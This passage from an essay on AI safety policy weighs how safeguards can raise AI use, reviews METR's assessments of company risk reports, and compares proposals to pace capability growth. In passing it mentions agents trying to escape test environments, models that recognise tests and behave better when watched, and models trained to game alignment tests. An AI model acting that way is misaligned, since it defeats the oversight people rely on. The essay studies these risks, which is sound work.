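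Incidents also vary in seriousness, so counting them isn't enough. Eight accidental deletions could easily do less damage than two deliberate attempts to escape a test environment. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was.

### Questions for a research project

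Few research teams can run a trial before choosing a project, but they can ask some of the same questions:

- What does the work make safer, and will it still help with much more capable systems?
- Who will use it, including people the team did not have in mind?
- How much extra use will it bring, and how dangerous is that use?
- What will people stop using, building or funding because of it?
- How easily could people reverse these changes?

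Suppose a team wants to build a free tool for restoring files that AI agents delete by mistake. The tool would make deletions safer but couldn't take back an email. Some companies that now let their agents read files but not change them would install it and start allowing changes. That would expose them to a new danger, because an agent could fill a file with plausible errors that nobody notices for months. A company could go back to read-only access in an afternoon, unless it had laid off the staff who used to edit the files.

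These answers are reasons to add a record of every change, or a limit on how many files an agent can alter in an hour, rather than to abandon the tool. I expect the questions will often be more useful for improving a project than for deciding whether to do it.

The EA Forum post that models a lab's response to safety work also gives advice on choosing projects. Other things being equal, it favours work that developers will take a long time to offset with more capability, and work that reduces risk by more than people realise, since developers respond to the safety they perceive. A commenter on the post suggests that researchers should correct people who overestimate what a project has achieved. The post also recommends considering work that doesn't itself make systems safer, such as tests that show a developer its model is less safe than it believed.

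Taken to an extreme, the advice about perception would favour making systems safer in secret. The post mentions this but notes that a safety idea is usually useless unless the developer knows about it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to tell which safeguards work.

### Reasoning to any conclusion you like

People can easily skew arguments about indirect effects in favour of their own work. In the invented case, the safeguard does harm if the rival's chance falls to 20 per cent and helps if it falls to 40. Someone who has spent two years building the safeguard will probably find 40 per cent more plausible, someone building the rival will prefer 20, and neither can prove the other wrong.

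A commenter on the EA Forum criticized researchers who say their work advances AI's capabilities but advances alignment more. The commenter argued that most of the benefits these researchers cite haven't happened yet, so they can reach whatever conclusion they want. The commenter also found it suspicious that people so often conclude that their own work is good.

The researcher who started that discussion also objected that such claims add up kinds of research that can't replace each other. Some alignment research goes faster when more people work on it at once, but some has to happen in sequence because each idea builds on the one before. Suppose the sequential research needs 25 years and extremely capable AI is 26 years away. Work that brings the AI forward by two years leaves too little time, even if it also produces 900 years' worth of parallel research. The numbers are only illustrative,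 but a project can look good in total and still make the hardest part of the problem impossible to solve in time.

People who oppose a safety project have the same flexibility, because nearly any improvement might discourage some better alternative that nobody has built. A critic should at least be able to name the alternative, explain how the improvement would make it less likely, and say what evidence would change their mind. It also helps to write down estimates before working out what they imply, and to ask for a second set from someone who would prefer the opposite answer.

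Someone who ignores indirect effects is still guessing about them. In the invented case, they would be assuming that use stays at 1 million tasks and that the rival's chance stays at 50 per cent, and the assumption about use would be badly wrong. But the less direct an effect is, the more evidence a person should want before letting it outweigh a benefit they can measure.

### What evaluators check now

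AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to assess more than individual models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR considers regular company-wide assessments more promising than assessing a single model at its release. In the invented case, a test at release would find 4 incidents per million tasks, but a company-wide review six months later could also find that use had doubled.

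Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both the company's models and the safeguards around them. It argues, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the forms of misalignment it knows about. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so might behave better in tests than in real use.

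Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of that report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

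When judging alignment work, it matters whether the risk is low because of safeguards or because the models have limited capability. If limited capability keeps the risk low, the protection will weaken as models improve. A company that wrongly credited its safeguards might expand the use of its models, adding risk without any safety gain from the safeguards to offset it.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models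 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

More access did not let the public see more of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern about an indirect effect is legitimate, but it is also convenient for a company with commercial secrets, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the concern or the secrets mattered more.

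In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone has worked out how to measure the risk. There are no settled methods for testing whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. So for the most serious dangers, even the incident rate with a safeguard in place is partly a guess.

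Estimates of the effects on society are rarer still. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society and its institutions. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level. Capability tests are likely to miss both rebound and entrenchment, because rebound appears mainly in how people use a system and entrenchment appears mainly in which systems a society builds.

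### Limits that could preserve a safety gain

If a regulator in the invented case kept use at 1 million tasks a month, the safeguard would reduce incidents to 4 and would be worth having even if it ended the rival's chances. With a 20 per cent chance of the rival, the limit could be looser, since the safeguard still reduces expected incidents as long as use stays below 1.75 million tasks a month. Such a limit keeps increased use from cancelling the whole safety gain, but it also prevents some useful work.

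Most current proposals would limit how quickly AI becomes more capable rather than how much people use it. Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models faster and faster. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

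A fixed wait has the advantage that better safeguards don't shorten it, as they can when a company holds back a model until its misuse filters improve. Evaluators get the same number of days however safe the model appears. But the company can still use its older models during the wait, and it may offset the delay by moving faster afterwards.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He optimistically assumes that six more generations would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days in total. The wait Amodei proposes requiring by law would add about 12 to 18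 months over the same six generations, a much more serious delay.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Amodei, by contrast, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

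In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. AI labs would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This could stop a lab from releasing a dangerous system, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve a safety gain, because better safeguards would let labs move on to more capable systems sooner. If "adequate" always meant the same level of risk, the rule would hold risk roughly steady, much as Wilde believed drivers do. To reduce risk over time, the standard would have to become stricter as AI improved.

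Limiting capability also requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's predictions of what comes next are as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures in December and offered to work with OpenAI, but he criticised the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

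I find that last criticism especially worrying. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. A limit on perplexity could therefore encourage more of the training that both companies had slowed. Using several measures would make this less likely, particularly if some tested how well a model completes long tasks.

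Keeping the alternative viable can also preserve a safety gain. In the invented case, every 10 percentage points added to the rival's chance of adoption prevents an expected 0.6 incidents a month, so restoring that chance from 20 to 50 per cent would lower expected monthly incidents from 6.8 to 5. Improving the safeguard to allow only 3 incidents per million tasks would lower them to 5.2, if use stayed the same and the rival's chance stayed at 20 per cent.

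A funder could use such figures to divide money between safer agents and designs such as LawZero's predictor. Regulators could write safety standards that a very different design can meet. Even if the rival never replaced the agent, funding small pilots would show whether it had only 2 incidents per million tasks, one of the guesses the calculation depends on.
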